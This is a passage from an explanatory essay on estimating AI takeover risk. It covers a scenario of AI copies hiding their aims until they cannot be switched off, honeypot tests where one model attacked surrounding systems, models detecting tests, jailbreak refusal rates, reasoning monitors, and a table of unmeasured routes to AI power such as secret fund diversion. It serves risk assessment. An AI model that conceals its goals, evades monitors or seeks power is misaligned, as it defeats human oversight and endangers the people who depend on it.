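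He also argues that governments and donors should have arguments as strong as their concern about AI risk. As examples of that concern, he cites Britain's 2023 summit on AI risk, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. He adds that if the case for existential risk is weaker than its supporters think, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

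His point about assumptions is good, and the six questions are one way to act on it. His point about policy applies less widely, because many safety measures don't depend on the argument he criticizes. Even if no AI system ever seeks power, a company has good reason to restrict a model that can break into networks, because criminals would like to use it.

80,000 Hours is willing to act under much more uncertainty. It considers the argument for extreme risk strong but not decisive, and thinks that even a 1% chance of human extinction deserves serious effort. It notes that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI is easy to control, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Unlike airline crash rates, which come from records of past flights, this figure is a guess, and the true risk could be far higher or lower.

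80,000 Hours also explains why AI systems might try to seize power even though most clever people don't. People are usually about evenly matched and gain a lot by cooperating, whereas AI systems might greatly outmatch people and need nothing from them. In one of its scenarios, companies run hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level system. The copies hide their aims until people depend on them for too much of the economy's work to switch them off.

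In this scenario, people lose their advantage before any open conflict starts. Assessors can look for signs of that loss in the meantime, for example by measuring how long a hospital or a bank could keep going without its AI systems. The absence of attempts to take power is also weak evidence about later risk, because systems that expected their position to improve would have a reason to wait.

Expert opinion doesn't settle how large the risk is. 80,000 Hours reports that reviewers of Carlsmith's argument put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. Averaging these estimates would hide what people disagree about. Two people could both say 5% even if one thinks AI systems will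 rarely seek power and the other thinks they will often seek it but nearly always fail.

### What a "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates its models' abilities under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. A model is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

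GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating. In one test, it combined flaws in a well-defended browser so that opening a single file let it run commands on the user's computer. The rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, not how likely it is to attack anyone or whether an attack would bring lasting power.

OpenAI separately tested the model's willingness to attack with honeypots, which are decoy targets set up to catch attackers. It gave models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, behaved better in these tests. But a model that detected a honeypot would also leave it alone, and AI models often seem to detect when they are being tested.

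Safeguards for a model like Astra have to address both criminals who misuse it and the model acting on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other layers, including a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it.

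After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security. The pause addressed a risk inside the company, where a model can do damage before its release.

### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators can test a developer's claims, but only as far as the developer gives them access. The public may see even less, as with METR's redacted report on AI research at Anthropic.

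An evaluator inside an AI company is well placed to notice a model misusing the developer's processors, but would learn little about a distant benefits office that has stopped checking the model's recommendations. The table compares what researchers have measured in each area with what they have hardly measured.

| Area | Measured fairly well | Hardly measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Finding flaws and breaking into test networks | Evading alert defenders and keeping access for months |
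| Money | Trading and short business trials | Secretly diverting an employer's money and building wealth |
| Persuasion | Single conversations with strangers | Months of private advice to an official |
| Delegated authority | Whether people follow advice in experiments | How many real decisions people no longer check, and whether they could take them back |
| AI research | Efficiency on problems with a clear score | Secret use of processors or interference with a successor's training |
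| Groups of AI systems | Copying cheats and fixing prices in simulations | Pooling resources to gain power over people |

Researchers know most about how AI systems could gain control of computer networks, because they can build a copy of a network, let a model attack it and count the successes without harming anyone. They know much less about delegated authority, although it may be the easiest kind of power for an AI system to gain. An AI system can gain it without anyone breaking a rule or seeking power, so there may be no incident to report.

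Hacking is the easiest danger to test, but a developer that publishes a detailed cybersecurity rating and nothing about delegation may give the impression that hacking is the main danger.

### Why an estimate needs a date

The answers to all six questions can change within weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra had reached it. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) also updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions, so two scores for the same model may not be comparable.

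Better defenses lower a risk estimate, and more capable attackers raise it. Suppose the company with the old accounts tightens its security and halves the agent's chance of success on each attempt to 0.25%. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts falls from 63% to 39%. If a better model then raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the overall chance rises to 87%. Cheaper computing would raise it further by allowing more attempts.

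An estimate is therefore useful only with a record of the model, its tools, the safeguards and the defences it faced. A change in any of these is a better reason to repeat the assessment than a yearly schedule. For example, Carlsmith made his original 40% estimate for the fifth premise before AI agents were finding software flaws in bulk and before defenders were using those agents to fix them.
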